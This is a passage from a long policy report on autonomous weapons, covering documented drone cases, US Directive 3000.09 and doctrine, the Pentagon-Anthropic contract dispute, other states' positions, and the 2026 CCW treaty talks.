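Readable code is much better evidence than a computer of unknown purpose. However, this evidence comes only from the Ukrainian officers and investigators who examined the wreckage, and they have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. They could remove much of the doubt by giving a copy of the module to a laboratory in a neutral country.

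People who accept the findings still disagree about what the drone decided. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) treats it as a fully autonomous weapon. According to the Times, nobody had designated a target; the operators launched the drone towards an area where its software was to look for any object of a type it had learned to recognise. Salon calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomy than the V2U's, saying that people had selected the petrol station and the software only the final aim point.

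The drone's code might show what its operators had chosen to attack. If the drone would have dived at a propane tank anywhere along its route, they had chosen a type of object. If it would attack only inside the station, they had chosen the station, and the software would have selected the tank much as a missile aims for a ship's engine. In either case, nobody approved the attack after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would have taken more than eight minutes to fly from the front, and no operator could see who was near the building when it arrived.

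Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The three people died because the drone missed, as piloted drones also do. As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake them for a target. A pilot with a working camera might have steered away from the apartment building, or might still have hit it.

### Interceptors, ground robots and the "Army of Robots"

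Interceptor drones are likely candidates for more autonomy because they attack other drones. Ukraine uses large numbers of them against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. Usually a pilot flies the interceptor towards a drone that radar has found, and on some models software takes over for the last stretch. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned sentry drones that would stand in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch by themselves at incoming attack drones. Like Phalanx, they would target munitions and have seconds to react, but they would be small and airborne. The sky above a trench is also full of friendly drones, which may look much like the enemy's.

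Ground robots have so far been less autonomous than their reputation suggests. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns. Bondar notes that people operated all of them remotely, so humans still made the decision to fire. Such robots mostly do transport work. NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026) cites official figures of about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and early September 2026. Ukraine also builds the Hyena, a four-wheeled vehicle that carries explosives up to an enemy dugout.

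Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, launched the "Army of Robots" on 26 September, a private initiative to invest in robotics companies and develop its own technology. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and a successful assault without infantry within twelve, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) reports that his related investment fund also plans to back jet-powered interceptor drones and cheap AI-guided missiles. Most coverage presented the plan much as Livingstone (2026) did in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*.

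The initiative's material is inconsistent about human control. Its website calls for "full autonomy", but the narrator of its launch video promises that people "control the systems from a safe distance". Fedorov could reach both of his goals with remotely operated machines. A humanoid robot controlled by a soldier would be no more autonomous than the vehicles at Lyptsi. These are plans, and Fedorov no longer commands anyone. Soldiers would still have to occupy any ground the robots cleared.

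### Sudan and the Middle East

Both sides in Sudan's civil war rely heavily on drones. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. Reports of such strikes establish what the drone hit and sometimes who sent it, but seldom how it found its target. The damage could look the same whether a pilot steered the drone, it flew to stored coordinates, or a target-seeking program guided it. Pilots and stored coordinates are more common, so a claim that a program found the target would need wreckage like that from Zaporizhzhia to be persuasive.

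The Israeli army said in 2021 that it had used swarms of small drones to find militants in Gaza, and New Scientist described this as the first AI-guided drone swarm in combat. The army's claim did not establish that the drones also chose what to strike. The better-documented uses of AI in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, which propose targets for people to approve.

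### How strong the evidence is

The table lists the cases from strongest to weakest evidence that no person approved the target. In the last three, the evidence suggests that a person did.

| Case | What the machine reportedly did | Basis of the claim | Had a person chosen the target? | Evidence that no person approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Picked what to hit at or near a petrol station | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage without antennas and of readable code | The area, and perhaps the station | Strong for the aim point, fairly strong for the target |
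| V2U without modems, late 2025 | Searched for and attacked targets | Wreckage and software analysis, reported by Bondar | Apparently only the area | Fairly strong |
| Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut | Searched an area and attacked | The developer's word, and damage found later | Only the area, on his account | Moderate to weak |
| Seven V2Us, May 2025 | Left their route and attacked vehicles | Reports of how they flew | Unclear, because an operator may have had a link | Weak |
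| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | May have attacked without a link | Wording of a UN report; STM denies the capability | Unknown | Weak |
| Shahed MS001 | Picked targets by priority | A Ukrainian officer's claim; the wreckage held a modem | Unknown | Weak |
| Drone swarms in Gaza, 2021 | Helped to find militants | Israeli army statements | Probably | Very weak |
| Drone strikes in Sudan | Reached and hit a target | Reports of damage and casualties | Probably | Very weak |
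| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Flew on after losing the signal | SBU statements and pilots' video | Yes | Points to a person |
| Strike on a probable tank, November 2025 | Steered the last stage | Account in Salon | Yes | Points to a person |
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Carried weapons under remote control | Account in CSIS | Yes | Points to a person |

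## Government policy on human control since 2012

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive would allow a weapon like Russia's V2U, which apparently searches an area with no radio link to anyone, if senior Pentagon officials approved it before formal development and again before it entered service.

The directive aims to reduce the risk of failures that lead to "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon effective. Unintended engagements are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

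### How a weapon gets approval

The Department of Defense puts a proposed weapon through a procedure with five steps:

1. Staff check whether the directive applies. It does not cover mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles.
2. They check whether the weapon falls under one of four exemptions. If it does, they record the reason and the weapon goes through ordinary procurement.
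3. Before formal development of any other autonomous weapon, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research, and the three officials decide again. By now they need results from realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures. The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct behaviour that nobody intended.
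5. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that they fall outside the approval, both reviews start again.

The four exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage only materiel (equipment) and defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack;
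- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks the one howitzer an operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a second mode that searches for howitzers | Yes | A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous |
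| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets over a staffed base | No | It defends people and fires only at equipment |
| A supervised gun that shoots attack drones approaching a crewless patrol boat | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel and fires only at equipment |
| A supervised gun that shoots intruders at the base's fence | Yes | Its targets are people |
| A jammer that picks out drones by itself and cuts their radio links | No | It is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
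| A swarm that hunts for one model of tank | Yes | A model of tank is not a specific target group |

In ordinary military usage, "materiel" includes ships, tanks and aircraft, so an exempt defensive weapon could fire by itself at an attacking bomber with a crew aboard.

The exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use, so they would be easy to abuse if units could freely change that use later. To prevent this, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. For example, a brigade that received a semi-autonomous drone could not switch on a search mode in response to enemy jamming without that approval.

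On request, the US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews required before formal development and before fielding in cases of "urgent military need". Heavy jamming in a war that is going badly would surely count. Even without a waiver, formal development starts only after a preliminary design review for most programmes, and fielding does not include tests, exercises or experiments. Engineers can therefore design, build and fly a good deal before they need senior approval.

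### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It interprets the human judgment the policy requires as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. An officer who knows that an enemy column is in an otherwise empty desert can exercise that judgment when launching the tank-hunting swarm there, and nobody has to approve the individual strikes.

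Just Security nevertheless interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. This is consistent with a policy that allows such weapons once the officials approve them, since no approval is publicly known. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have neither confirmed nor denied that the United States is developing such weapons, but have said that competitors might compel it to do so.

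The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. One law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it. A second requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a third requires notice of any waiver. These laws do not limit what officials may approve, but they make it harder to approve something without anyone in Congress knowing. That may matter a fair amount if the committees read the reports and object.

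### Doctrine: the targeting publication of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the official account of how the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not disclose the revision publicly, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts an evolution towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", which would take people out of the loop.

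This forecast does not authorise any weapon. Doctrine shapes how staffs plan and train, but a commander who wanted an autonomous weapon would still need one that had passed the senior reviews or had an exemption. The document also warns forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use.

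Doctrine may matter more for software such as Maven, which helps to choose targets but does not fire, because the directive applies only to weapons. A staff does not need the approval of three senior officials to let software open a target file, gather the intelligence and assign an aircraft while an officer monitors, and a change of doctrine could be enough to make this normal. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a software chain as a weapon system. That would bring the chain under the directive, but reviewers might then have to examine a great deal of ordinary planning software.

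When Bloomberg News asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. It is harder to accept as an account of American weapons in general, because Phalanx in automatic mode fires at missiles without anyone approving the shot. The official could answer that Phalanx does not use AI, or that the critical decision is switching it on. But if switching a weapon on is the critical decision, the assurance rules out very little, because the officer who launched the swarm into the desert was also in the loop.

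The assurance also goes further than the directive, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice for weapons that have passed review without violating its own policy.

### Rules: the directive that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and required him to review the directive every year after that. By 4 December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, and the 2023 text was still the latest public one.

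That is weak evidence that no new version exists. The public did not learn of the April doctrine for two months, and the law on notifying Congress does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone else. But the Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, and it would be odd to keep a rule secret when defence companies have to design their products around it.

The memorandum gives little detail on what the update should change. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's general policy, parts of which could lead to opposing changes. Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer or faster reviews. They are also to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which could mean more tests. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability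 to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop would meet that definition, and a system in which an officer can only stop the next launch might also meet it.

Some outside advice has concerned what the directive should cover. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This overstates the gap, since the 2023 version requires developers to test AI in weapons for robustness and to retest after changes, though it leaves the methods to other offices. Just Security has called for the update to explain where "agentic warfare" fits, a term the company Scale AI uses for software that plans and carries out several steps on its own.

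### Organisation: the Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

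The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in December. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get a first version working. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gave the team until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress, but that the Senate has to confirm the commander and the wide budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence bill contains a similar command under another name. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has,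 according to the memo.

The command's name uses "autonomous" in a different sense from the directive. Under the memo, the command's mission is to supply cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which would include drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target. The Army's orders under the project, issued on 1 October, call for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, but that phrase does not specify whether a soldier would approve each target.

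The plan does not change who must approve an autonomous weapon, but it may change how many weapons come up for approval and how fast their sponsors want an answer. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which the project's leaders wrote that the Pentagon would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance". The first two fit easily with the directive because exercises do not count as fielding, but combat does. A company could demonstrate a new search mode on a training range, but a unit could not try it in a war without the second approval or a waiver. The under secretaries who give that approval work for the defense secretary, who wants the systems quickly.

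### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed about whether a supplier may hold the military to a stricter rule than the military's own. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of how the dispute began. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

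Anthropic was already working closely with the military. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first company of its kind to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) But on 26 February 2026 he said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic later added that operational decisions belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations.

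Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But he objected to a company writing that into a contract. According to Common Dreams, he called use for "all lawful purposes" a commonsense request, warned that Anthropic's terms could jeopardise military operations and put soldiers at risk, and said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The Justice Department later argued in court that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and might disable military systems during an operation.

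Even if neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon wanted Claude in fully autonomous weapons, they disagreed over what the contract should allow. No American law bans such weapons, and the directive allows them after review, so a contract for all lawful purposes would cover any that officials approved later. Anthropic's clause would have still applied if the policy changed, and three months afterwards the president ordered a new directive. The Pentagon objected to the clause because, in its view, an elected government should be able to change its weapons policy without asking a supplier, and a commander needs to know in advance that the software will work.

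The clause probably mattered less for drones than for planning software. The drones in Ukraine find targets with small vision programs that run onboard, whereas a model like Claude normally runs in a data centre that a jammed drone cannot reach. Such a model could more plausibly assign targets to a swarm before launch.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the laws are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage and that no American company had publicly received the label before. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate lawsuits, and the courts reached opposite decisions.

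In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. She found that it had acted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

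The majority in Washington relied on the fact, which Anthropic did not dispute, that the company builds restrictions into Claude. One risk the statute covers is that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the judges took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which makes a supplier's motive irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They rejected the company's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its views on AI safety, though they said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, which concerned a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and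 upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

The majority's worry about reliability is reasonable, since a model that refuses a task during an operation is a problem whatever the reason. But that worry is a better argument for not buying Claude than for the designation, which also stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and it does not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or wise.

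Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small number to base a prediction on.

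The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on for its missions, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year. Suppliers can still refuse to sell, but they can now attach few conditions to a sale, so the government has to set any limits on autonomous weapons.

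### Britain, China and Israel

British Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2017 described an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and direction. No weapon in service could do that, so Britain gave up little when it said that it did not intend to develop autonomous weapons. The ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard that is hard to define precisely. The policy does not require real-time supervision and accepts that people can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. Its example is a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

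China's main statement is a working paper it submitted to the CCW expert group in 2022. It defines "unacceptable" weapons as those with all five extreme features on China's earlier list. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Many weapons fall into neither group. The original Harpy, for example, cannot be recalled, so it is not acceptable, but it attacks only radars, so it is not unacceptable either. The paper is a proposal for diplomats, and China has published no approval procedure like the American one, so outsiders cannot check what its own forces must do.

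Israel has said the least about human control. In 2018 it told the expert group that human judgment would be an integral part of introducing lethal autonomous weapons, and that this judgment could be exercised in research, programming, testing and approval as well as in the decision to use the weapon. Under this view, a programmer's choices years before a war contribute to human judgment over an attack. Israel promised a man in the loop for its guns on the Gaza border, but the 2018 statement contains no general promise of that kind.

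Each government would apply a different test to a drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket launchers after jamming has cut its link. The United States would require two senior reviews or a waiver. Britain would ask whether the limits set at launch provided enough human involvement for that place and enemy. Under China's paper, the drone would not be acceptable, because nobody could suspend it, but it would be unacceptable only if it also had the other extreme features. Under Israel's statement, the judgment of the people who designed, tested and launched it could be sufficient.

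## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons and the retreat from the mine ban

No treaty sets a common test for autonomous weapons, so the United States, Britain, China and Israel would each judge the same jammed drone differently. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years. Some campaigners would rather follow the example of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW and without the largest military powers. That ban influenced even the armies of states that never joined it, but five European countries have recently left.

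### The consensus rule

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal passes unless one of the 128 parties formally objects. The rule also covers procedure, so a party can delay a meeting by objecting to its agenda or to who may attend. In 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The meeting's president had been nominated on the understanding that the format would be shortened, and delegations skipped the general debate.

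The convention is a framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A government that opposes rules on autonomous weapons could therefore let others adopt a protocol and decline to join. The opponents have preferred to block a protocol, perhaps because they expect it to put pressure on states that do not join too.

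Consensus also has defenders, because it gives the major powers a reason to take part. South Korea, Japan and Singapore made versions of this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Singapore said that a binding treaty without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective.

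### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, which ran from 2014 to 2016. They then set up the group of governmental experts, which in 2019 agreed on eleven non-binding principles. One is that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking them. The American delegation proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. The delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate"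 possible measures.

In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). They were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or a code. The group had thirty days of formal meetings over three years.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

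Officially, the group adopted its report on Friday 4 September. That evening the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The session ended in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The elements have five parts, by the chair's account:

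- the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of control and human judgement;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life;
- provisions on responsibility and accountability.

They are not legally binding. Türkiye put on record that "must" in the text only restates a state's existing duties, and that those duties vary with the treaties the state has joined.

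Before the text was adopted without a vote, the chair also recorded the group's understanding of the characterisation, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. On that understanding, the words about capability apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. This seems to mean that the characterisation covers a drone able to kill people even when its user sends it against an unstaffed radar. That would address much of the worry that the phrase about loss of life had narrowed the definition. Like the American directive, the chair distinguished a "specific group of targets", which people have identified themselves, from a category within which the weapon chooses. The characterisation therefore covers the swarm that lost sight of its tanks and searched for any tanks of that model.

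These understandings are in the chair's statement and not in the paragraph itself, so a government could later dispute them. Colombia asked that future work build on them as well as on the report.

The chair circulated four full drafts between December 2025 and 3 September 2026, and delegations removed a good deal of material before adoption. The table compares earlier drafts with the adopted text.

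| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires (July) | Weaker; Brazil said it fell short of this existing prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required (July) | Removed |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban (July) | No specific ban |
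| Only targets that are military by nature | Included (December) | Absent, having gone by July |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Human role | Judgement and control, with detailed measures | Control and human judgement, with some measures |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening widely supported provisions. But part of the difficulty was that delegations were drafting rules without having settled their legal status. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing, among other things. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked turning existing duties into advice. He left the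 paragraph for possible future negotiations.

At the same session, the chair changed the rules on risk so that they ensure a weapon "can be understood", rather than that people do understand it, because understanding itself is hard to guarantee. An operator who approves a strike in four seconds without opening the picture could satisfy the new wording but not the old.

The text requires control and human judgement as a way to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. Italy noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", so a commander who sets limits before launch might meet the requirement. Türkiye insisted that the text does not require constant direct control. Several delegations, including the American one, used the word order "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control itself has to be human.

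The requirement's purpose also limits how much human control it demands. If people must keep control only so that attacks are lawful, a weapon whose attacks were reliably lawful might need very little. The elements offer little support for the view that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, especially now that the reference to ethics is gone.

Some gaps in the text remain because the group ran out of time on practical matters. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. The United States also wanted more work on when a modification needs a review. The text thus doesn't settle whether an army that updates its drones' software every week would need to review each update.

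### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

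In 2025 the resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". It did not require further consultations in New York, which disappointed campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Anews reports that the ICRC cites 163 states in favour for 2026 and describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

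A vote for such a resolution commits a government to less than it may appear. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) counted 130 countries that supported a legally binding instrument. A month later Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to start negotiating, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, which is still a majority. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had counted only 40 countries that called for new law, so support has grown a great deal, though the two groups may count differently.

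### The review conference of November 2026

At the review conference on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

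At the September meeting, Russia had said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because the law of war already applies in full. It also expected the weapons to reduce the harm that war does, and it wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Letting each state choose would defeat the purpose of a common rule, since states could comply by describing whatever they already do.

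The American objection was more about timing and method. The United States said that the experts still had to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a Head Topics report written before the conference ended, put the American proposal at five years. It is fair to argue for settling the details first, because armies could interpret a vague treaty as they liked. But parties can also settle details during negotiations, and the United States had helped to remove some of them from the text in September.

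Israel's reasons received less attention. In earlier rounds of talks it argued that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians, a view close to that of Russia and the United States.

Procedural disputes took up much of the week. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedural rules, according to the Greek site Infocom. Head Topics reports that Russia's objection to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, forced delegates into informal talks. The dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were complying with the convention's existing rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that failure.

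The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on Swiss public radio and television, gives the compromise word as "develop". The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

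The new mandate on autonomous weapons does not specify a convention, and that omission probably matters more than the choice of the verb "elaborate." Governments have used that verb for treaties before, including the UN convention on cybercrime, but the mandate of that convention's drafting committee specified a convention from the start. Every party can still object when the autonomous weapons group reports.

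The mandate has moved somewhat. In 2021 the parties agreed to discuss "possible measures", in 2023 elements of an instrument, and in 2026 an instrument. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. All three descriptions are reasonable, because the decision makes a treaty possible but doesn't commit anyone to one.

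### The two-tier proposal and the case against a treaty

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC, for example, would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and limit how armies use the others.

The ICRC proposed in August to forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. It would cover an automatic sentry gun and a drone that searches for soldiers, but not one that searches for tanks. The ICRC cites the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that, outside the battlefield, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human-rights law permits police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them.

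Opponents of a binding treaty raise several objections besides the claim that existing law is enough. India warned in September against stigmatising new technology and ignoring the different threats that countries face. Türkiye did not want the elements to become the basis for any binding instrument, and sought assurances that companies would not have to share source code. Watson's *Kein klares Mandat für Verhandlungen über Ächtung von «Killerroboter»* reported in 2021 that diplomats saw little use in a ban signed by dozens of countries that did not make the weapons.

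The last objection is the most serious, because a treaty that only unarmed or unthreatened states join would hardly change what happens in Ukraine. But Ukraine, which uses AI-guided drones against Russia every day, was itself among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua. Waiting for every major power to agree also lets the least willing government set the timetable.

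Supporters have two ways to proceed without such agreement. The first is Article 8 of the CCW. If a state proposes a protocol and a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree, the UN secretary-general convenes a conference to negotiate it, open to all states. The 70 parties that already favour negotiations would be enough. However, states must also adopt the protocol as they adopted the convention, by consensus. One country may therefore be unable to stop negotiations from starting but still able to block the resulting protocol.

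The other way is to move the talks out of the CCW. Human Rights Watch has recommended a separate process since at least 2021, citing the treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving elsewhere would deepen divisions.

### How the mine ban was made

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on land mines but could not agree to prohibit antipersonnel mines. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to return the following year and sign one. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea and, when the others refused, did not sign. Russia, China, India, Israel and both Koreas did not join either.

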